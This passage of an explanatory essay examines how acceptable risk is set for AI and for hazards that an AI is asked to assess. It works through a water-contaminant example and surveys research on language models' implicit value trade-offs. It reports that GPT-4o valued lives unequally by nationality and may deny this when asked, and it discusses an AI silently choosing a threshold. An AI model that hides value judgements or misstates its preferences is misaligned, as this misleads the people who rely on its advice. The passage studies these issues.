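| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side is 5. This is less than 6, so people should not use AI at all, whatever the curvature. Jones calls both yearly risks "completely made up" and says he does not mean to give an exact answer.

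In a second version, he considered a single risk that people take when they adopt AI and calculated the highest risk worth taking. The table also includes a case where AI immediately brings infinite consumption, and one where it halves death rates and so raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|
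| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk, because there is a limit to how much consumption can improve a life. On the scale Jones uses, a year of life is worth 6 today and could never be worth more than 7. Someone who would otherwise stay at 6 should therefore accept at most a 1 in 7 chance of death to reach 7. Jones's figure is half of that because he assumes that consumption would grow by 2% a year without AI, which leaves less to gain from AI. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk so much because the value of extra years has no such limit.

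Giving future generations more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable risk of human extinction. When Jones did this with γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halved death rates, it rose from 30% to 91%, because people in later generations would live longer too.

The yearly extinction risk and the effect of AI on growth are questions of fact, even if nobody can answer them yet. Curvature is harder to classify. Economists can study how people gamble with money, but no such study covers a choice between extinction and a 55-fold rise in consumption. Jones doubts curvature values of 1 or less partly because they imply that people should accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption, which he finds "unappealing". He is using a judgement about acceptable risk to help choose an assumption that is supposed to help determine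 the acceptable risk.

His method also depends on value choices that γ does not reflect. It treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people think the first is worse, and they would set a stricter limit. He adds that poor people have more to gain from growth and might accept a larger gamble than rich people. A single limit based on average American consumption would impose the same gamble on both groups, including people who would refuse it.

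The same value of life can support heavy spending on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, multiplies $10 million by an assumed 1% risk to get $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person in the United States. After allowing for how well the spending might work, he finds that spending at least 1% of national income a year is justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. This use of the method is more modest because nobody has to decide that a given chance of extinction is acceptable. It still applies the value of life to a much larger risk than usual, since EPA normally applies its own figure to risks of 1 in 1,000 or less.

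*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), named after a slang term for the probability of an AI catastrophe, reaches a similar conclusion with different equations. In its model, a planner who wants to maximise everyone's welfare would give up a substantial share of consumption even when the long-run risk seems almost negligible.

### Whether developers should state a number

Numerical risk limits would let people compare different dangers. If a company stated its limits for cyberattacks and biological weapons in expected deaths, it might find that it was much stricter about one than the other. Capability thresholds can make such differences hard to see, because skill at hacking and skill at biology have no common unit.

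Publishing a numerical risk threshold in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk its finished system carries is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues add that a risk threshold leaves developers free to find cheaper or better safeguards, whereas a rule requiring particular safeguards may soon be out of date.

Their main objection is that present estimates are poor. There have been few incidents to learn from, researchers do not understand well why AI systems fail, and the relevant information is split between companies, which know what their systems can do, and governments, which know more about who might attack. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was either 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. The wording would therefore have determined whether the estimate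 fell above or below a threshold of 7%.

Companies could also produce low estimates to get under a threshold. One remedy is to ask separate assessors about each step of an attack, such as obtaining a virus, growing it and releasing it, so that no assessor controls the final figure. This makes manipulation harder, but errors in the estimates can multiply across steps. If an attack has five steps and each estimate is half the true value, the final estimate is too low by a factor of 32.

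Ziosi and colleagues point out that discrimination and other rights violations are hard to express as a probability and a severity, and they warn that numerical scores can create a false sense of precision. A company that quantifies the risk of deaths but not of discrimination might neglect discrimination as a result.

A developer that copies a risk limit from another industry still has to choose which limit to copy. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The developer could pick the most convenient of these limits and truthfully claim to follow established practice.

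For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies state risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a system. They would give risk thresholds a larger role if risk estimates improved. Researchers have since made some progress on these estimates. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that breaks cyberattacks into steps, estimates how much AI helps with each, and combines the results. Researchers have already used it in nine models of cyber risk.

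Their compromise is sensible. Poor estimates are a reason not to let a number decide everything, but they don't justify keeping the number secret, because a company can say how much risk it would accept without knowing how much its system poses. Suppose it would accept a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe. If its assessors' estimates run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million, the system passes whichever estimate is right. If they run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, the system passes on some estimates and fails on others, and the company has to decide how much benefit of the doubt to give it. If the company had already published a safety margin, such as a rule to use the highest credible estimate, it would have to add safeguards or hold the system back.

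## An AI asked to set a safe threshold

A developer that publishes a limit on the risk from its own AI systems knows it is choosing how much risk to accept, but someone who asks an AI for a safe limit on another hazard may not realise that the answer also involves that choice.

Suppose a water company finds a contaminant in its supply and asks an AI for a safe limit. Each microgram per litre adds 2 in a million to a drinker's lifetime risk of death. A million people drink the water, and the level is now 50 micrograms per litre. One treatment plant would cut it to 5, and a second would cut it to 0.5.

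| Level (micrograms per litre) | Each person's lifetime risk | Expected deaths | Extra cost | Cost per extra death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | None | None |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | $300 million | $3.3 million |
| 0.5 | 1 in a million | 1 | $600 million | $67 million |

The AI can calculate the whole table from the company's figures. At the present level, for example, the expected number of deaths is 1,000,000 × 50 × 0.000002 = 100. But it also needs a rule for deciding what risk is acceptable before it can call any of the three levels safe.

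### Three rules and three limits

If the rule is that nobody should face a lifetime risk above 1 in 10,000, the limit is 0.0001 ÷ 0.000002 = 50, and the company can leave the water as it is.

An ordinary cost-benefit test that values preventing a death at $10 million leads to a different limit. The first plant costs $300 million and prevents 90 deaths, worth $900 million. The second costs $600 million and prevents nine more, worth $90 million. By this test, the company should build only the first, so the limit is 5.

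With a disproportion factor of 10, the company would have to spend up to $900 million to prevent the last nine deaths. It would then have to build both plants, and the limit would be 0.5. Regulators use versions of all three rules, which give limits that differ by a factor of 100 even though nobody disputes the facts about the contaminant.

The limit also depends on less obvious choices, such as the period the risk covers. If the company asks for a risk of "one in a million" and the AI takes this as a lifetime risk, the limit is 0.5. If the AI takes it as a yearly risk over 70 years, the lifetime risk is 70 in a million and the limit is 35.

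The AI also has to choose which levels to compare. Building both plants costs $900 million and prevents 99 deaths, a benefit valued at $990 million. An AI that compared only the strictest level, 0.5, with the present one would find that it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But the second plant costs far more than its benefits are worth, and the pair passes only because the first plant's benefits exceed its cost by even more.

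Some disagreements don't change the limit. If the AI judges each plant separately, any value between $3.3 million and $67 million per death prevented gives a limit of 5 in the ordinary test. The US transport department's $14.2 million and the $10.4 million implied by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposal are both well inside this range. An AI can find such ranges quickly, and the company can use them to see which questions it needs to settle.

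### Infants and the average consumer

Suppose 10,000 of the million people are infants, and a new study finds that infants are ten times as susceptible as the average consumer. At 50 micrograms per litre, each infant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from the contaminant. If the original average already included infants, the expected total is still 100 deaths, ten of them infants.

The cost-benefit test still gives 5, and a disproportion factor of 10 still gives 0.5, because both depend on the total. The individual risk limit of 1 in 10,000 still gives 50 for the average consumer, but it gives 5 if the AI applies it to infants. HSE's nuclear inspectors looked at the person at greatest risk, which would favour the stricter figure, but an AI that follows them adopts their view of whom the limit should protect.

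The choice between counting lives and counting years of life also becomes more important. Infants account for 10% of the deaths, but if each infant who dies loses 80 years and everyone else who dies loses 20, they account for about 31% of the years lost.

The study might suggest an option that the company did not mention, which is to supply bottled water for infants while it builds the first plant. For 10,000 infants at $500 each, this would cost $5 million a year. An AI that only picks a number from the list would miss that option.

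| Step | What the AI can compute or look up | What the AI would be deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the risk | 2 in a million for each microgram per litre | What to assume about doses too small to study |
| Count the harm | 90 deaths prevented, then nine | Whether to count deaths or years of life |
| Value the harm | Published values for preventing a death | Which value applies to this company |
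| Compare it with the cost | $900 million against $300 million, then $90 million against $600 million | How far cost may exceed benefit |
| Protect individuals | A 1 in 1,000 risk to infants at the present level | Whether the limit applies to infants or to the average consumer |

If a law or the company's instructions settle an entry in the last column, the AI can treat it as an input. If nobody has settled it, the AI's answer still depends on some choice, even if the AI never mentions one.

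### The price of a life in a language model's choices

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of human writing. Researchers have tried to measure the trade-offs between lives and money that the models' answers imply when nobody specifies how much weight to give each.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly made models choose between two outcomes, then gave each outcome a score that best explained the choices. For lives saved in different countries, they fitted a curve:

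score for saving N lives = a × ln(N) + b

The numbers a and b can differ between countries. Suppose a is 1 for two countries, and b is 0 for the first and 2.3 for the second. Saving ten lives in the first country then scores ln(10) ≈ 2.3, the same as saving one life in the second. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the researchers calculated that roughly ten American lives were equivalent to one Japanese life. They noted that asking the model directly about such a preference may produce a denial.

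If this ratio carried over to the water company's question, the AI might value preventing a death at $10 million in Osaka and $1 million in Ohio. The first plant would then prevent $900 million worth of harm in Osaka but only $90 million in Ohio, which is less than the plant's cost. The AI would recommend 5 in Osaka and leave the level at 50 in Ohio.

Because the curve is logarithmic, going from ten lives saved to 100 adds no more to the score than going from one to ten. A cost-benefit test counts every death equally, so these scores would be a poor substitute for an official value even if they treated all countries alike.

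Later studies dispute how stable such preferences are. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, gave five models the same kind of choice, either with no writing task or while they were writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. The broad order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, but the rate at which a typical model exchanged money for a human life was 1.89 times as high in one context as in another. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay, but it did so for none of them when it had no writing task.

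A shift of that size could change the water limit. If the AI valued preventing a death at $5.3 million instead of $10 million, the ordinary test would still set the limit at 5. But with a disproportion factor of 10, preventing the last nine deaths would justify spending only about $477 million, less than the cost of the second plant, so the limit would rise from 0.5 to 5. The experiment did not include engineering reports, so the shift there could be larger or smaller.

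Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found that the choices were consistent but questioned whether they affect anything else. They repeated the method on seven models, and the fitted scores correctly predicted about 94% of the choices they had held back. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and other texts for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won. Texts written for outcomes a model favoured beat texts written for outcomes it ranked low in 51% of comparisons, no better than chance. By contrast, urging a model to make an effort produced the better text 77% of the time.

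This is a good reason not to treat the scores as goals that a model pursues in everything it does. It is less reassuring about the water limit, because recommending 5 instead of 0.5 is a choice between outcomes, which is much closer to the original test than essay quality is.

Models also differ in the prices they put on smaller harms. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) offered six models between €0.10 and €1,000 to put up with waiting, walking, hunger or pain. Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek consistently accepted modest sums, while Claude and GPT-4o required considerably more for the same discomforts. Even a single model's prices may be inconsistent. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether models' numerical judgements fit one stable dollar value for each item and found that they did not.

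### Caution, wording and human preferences

Models look more consistent in tests of how cautious they are. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models and 100 people three tasks: steering a drone, judging how urgently a patient needed care, and investing money. The researchers recorded each participant's judgment of the danger separately from the participant's choice, to distinguish a model that underestimates a danger from one that rates it accurately and takes the risk anyway.

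Five of the six models kept almost the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks, but Grok 4 took the most risk with the drone and the least in the other two. The models also covered a narrower range of attitudes to risk than the human participants. A water company that always used the same model might therefore get a consistent level of caution, but it would have no say in what that level was.

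The wording of a request can change the advice as well. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues gave seven models 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights. They described each probability either as a chance of success or as the matching chance of failure. The recommendation changed between "yes", "no" and "uncertain" in 32% of cases, but it switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6%. In the most common change, a model answered "uncertain" when given the chance of success and "no" when given the chance of failure.

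The company could describe its water as harmless to 9,999 people in 10,000 or as fatal to one in 10,000. The experiment used probabilities from 20% to 80%, so it doesn't show how much the choice of wording would matter for a risk this small. An easy precaution may be to convert the probabilities to a standard form. When the researchers did this in a smaller test, the share of recommendations that changed fell from 34% to 7%.

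Relying on a model's choices might be easier to defend if its answers matched what people want. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026), Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of life stories. The stories varied in income, age at death and working conditions, and the researchers used the choices to calculate how much income people would give up for a longer life. They collected the model's answers before publishing the survey, so the model could not have copied its results.

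The model predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. When it answered immediately, its valuations of long life and of hardship at work were within 50% of the human ones. When it reasoned first, they were off by 50% to 150%. Giving it information about the person, such as age and sex, did not meaningfully improve the match.

Errors of this size would not change the ordinary cost-benefit answer for the water. The limit would still be 5 even if the AI valued preventing a death at $25 million instead of $10 million. But the study measured what Americans would choose for their own lives, not what risk a company may impose on its customers. The researchers also estimated that, on average, a fifth of people truly preferred the less popular story in a pair, and a model that follows the majority leaves out those people's preferences.

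None of these experiments required a model to set a limit on a hazard. They show that models' trade-offs can vary with the setting and wording, and that some models are fairly consistent in how cautious they are. Researchers could test the water question directly by varying the country, wording and document type and recording the limit each model recommends.

### Hazard analysis and rules drafted with AI

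People have to work out what could go wrong before they can set a limit, and engineers have begun to use language models for this too. Analysts use one established method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, to look for accidents that happen even when every part works as designed. They map which person or device controls what, then ask how each action could be unsafe, for example if an operator opens a valve too late.

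*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to carry out this method, and applies the same method to the tool. The analysis identified several ways in which the tool could fail:

- Nobody logs one of the requests to the model.
- The rules that guide the model change between runs.
- The tool emails a report that still contains known errors.
- Somebody tampers with the description of the system and steers the result.

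These possible failures come from the researchers' reasoning, so they don't show how often such a tool goes wrong. They would still matter to the water company, because if the rules behind the AI changed between Monday and Friday, the recommended limit could move from 5 to 0.5, and without a log nobody could find out why.

Public officials have also started to use AI to write safety rules. In January 2026 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The report drew on department records and interviews with six staff members, one of whom said the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. According to meeting notes, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said the department wanted "good enough" rules and did not need perfect or even very good ones.

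The plan appears to be real, but the evidence does not show that AI has chosen a safety threshold. The aviation rule was still unpublished when ProPublica wrote about it, and the department did not respond to ProPublica's questions. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a rule. Gemini then produced a document that looked like a proposed regulation, but one person present recalled that the legal text, where a binding limit would normally appear, seemed to be missing.

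The same presenter reportedly dismissed most of what goes into the preambles of regulations as "word salad". The remark is worrying because American agencies use the preamble to explain their reasons. If Gemini wrote a persuasive justification for a number after somebody had picked it, the public would find the value choice even harder to see than it was in the EPA's 1979 ozone standard.

AI could help with other parts of the work. The department has an official value for preventing a death, which a model can use and cite when calculating the benefits of a new brake rule. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, told ProPublica it would make sense to try these tools, but with a lot of scepticism. Staff would need enough time and expertise to check the drafts, but the department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers,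 since President Trump returned to office.

### Four ways to answer

An AI could apply a binding standard and name it, give the water company the options and ask it to choose, choose a default and disclose it, or choose a threshold without disclosing the choice.

If the law already limits the contaminant to 5 micrograms per litre, the AI can give that figure with the regulation's name and date. Somebody with authority has made the value choice, and the company can check the source. This is the best answer when the standard fits the case. But officials may have written the standard for adults, before anyone studied infants, or for a different form of the contaminant. The AI may also have learned an old version, especially when regulators are revising their limits. It should state whom the standard protects and point out any mismatch. If the legal limit were 50 and the AI knew about the new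 study, it would be misleading to call 50 safe without mentioning that an infant's risk at that level is 1 in 1,000.

If no standard applies, the AI can present the three levels with their costs and expected deaths, and ask which rule to use. This leaves the decision with people. But questions take time to answer, and an engineer who asked for a number may not know what a disproportion factor is. Waiting can also lead to more deaths, about 1.3 for each year of delay if the 90 deaths that the first plant would prevent are spread evenly over 70 years.

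The AI could reduce this burden by asking only about the second plant. Both the cost-benefit test and a disproportion factor of 10 support the first, so the AI could recommend starting on it. The company would then have to decide whether to pay $67 million for each further death the second plant would prevent, and could consider this while work on the first began.

However well the AI words its question, it is asking the company, which pays for the plants, and not the people who drink the water. An engineer who answers "use the cheapest rule" is choosing for a million customers and may have no right to do so. The AI can at least suggest that the company take the decision to the regulator and publish the options.

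Choosing a default and disclosing it is quicker. The AI might write: "The limit is 5 micrograms per litre. I valued preventing a death at $10 million and used an ordinary cost-benefit test. A stricter test could give 0.5." It could take the value from a public source such as the OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, which gives base values for several groups of countries and explains how to adjust them. The company could then see whose figure it was using.

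However, people tend to stay close to the first number they see, which psychologists call anchoring. A manager who reads "5" may treat 4 or 6 as reasonable and never seriously consider 0.5. The disclosure can also get lost as others copy the number, as happened with the American figure of one in a million. Showing the alternatives before the recommendation might weaken the anchor, and giving the default an expiry date would force somebody to review it.

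If the AI chooses silently, it answers "5 micrograms per litre". This is short and clear, and it works well for choices that do not affect the result, since disclosing every rounding decision would bury the important ones. But if the AI silently chooses between 5 and 0.5, it hides a decision about nine deaths and $600 million. The company may then tell its customers that the limit was calculated, just as agencies have attributed their own policy choices to scientists.

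Choosing a rule without saying so is therefore hard to defend when other reasonable rules give different limits. The other three answers suit different circumstances, and the AI can combine them. In an emergency, it should give a protective default first and ask questions afterwards. For example, if the level suddenly rose to 5,000, a lifetime of drinking the water would carry a risk of 1 in 100, and the AI should advise people to stop drinking it while engineers investigate.

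### Developers' rules for their models

Some of the guidelines AI developers publish for their models bear on the water company's request. OpenAI's Model Spec tells a model not to steer users towards an agenda of its own and to present the main perspectives fairly on contested questions. When a request is unclear, the Spec recommends giving a robust answer or a safe guess, stating the assumptions behind it, and asking questions where appropriate. This is close to choosing a default and disclosing it.

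Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also covers requirements that a user does not state. Under it, Claude should consider the user's deeper goals and the implicit standards a good answer should meet, and ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Claude should also give balanced treatment to questions that lack moral or factual consensus.

A water company would certainly expect the limit to be legal even if it did not say so, which is a reason to look for a binding standard. But the company may also have an unstated wish to keep bills low, while its customers may want the safest water it can supply. If the AI infers only what the company wants, it takes the company's side in that conflict.

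The rules on contested questions help only if the model recognises that it has been asked one. A request for a safe concentration looks like a chemistry question, so the moral question in it is easier to miss than in a question about abortion. Developers could test models on requests like the water company's and check whether the answers identify the choice between rules for setting the threshold.

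### One default at many sites

Suppose 200 water companies, each with a million customers and the same contaminant, ask the same model for a limit. The model uses an ordinary cost-benefit test every time, and every company adopts a limit of 5. Compared with a limit of 0.5, this saves $120 billion and allows 1,800 more deaths. That trade may be reasonable, but it is a decision on the scale of national policy that no legislature or regulator has made.

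Using one default also has advantages. Residents of two similar towns would get the same protection, unlike people near the American waste sites that Kelly studied. A regulator would have only one method to check.

The drawback of companies using the same model is that they would all share its mistakes. Suppose 200 companies each hire their own consultant, and each consultant independently has a 5% chance of badly underestimating the risk to infants. On average ten companies will get bad advice, and the others' results may expose the error. If all 200 use one model with the same 5% chance of error, the average is still ten, but either every company gets good advice or none does. As with the village beside the chlorine tank, the average harm is the same but the worst outcome is much worse.

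Asking several models may give less protection than it seems to. Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences of more capable models were more alike, and suspected that overlapping training data was the reason. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found similar agreement about risk. The middle 90% of models put the chance of an AI catastrophe between 3.5% and 15.8%, and models released from March 2026 onwards agreed more closely than earlier ones. Human experts did not converge like this. If three models all recommend 5 micrograms per litre, the company may take this as independent confirmation when the models agree only because they learned from the same documents.

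A default can also change without the water companies noticing. If a developer updates its model and the new version applies a disproportion factor of 10, every company that asks again will hear that it needs the second plant. Each company should therefore record the version of the model, the rule and the value it used for preventing a death.

Regulators could remove much of the problem by publishing those values for AI tools to use, including the disproportion factor and the group whose risk the limit must control. The model would then apply a public standard at all 200 sites, and if the regulator revised it, the companies would know what had changed and who changed it.
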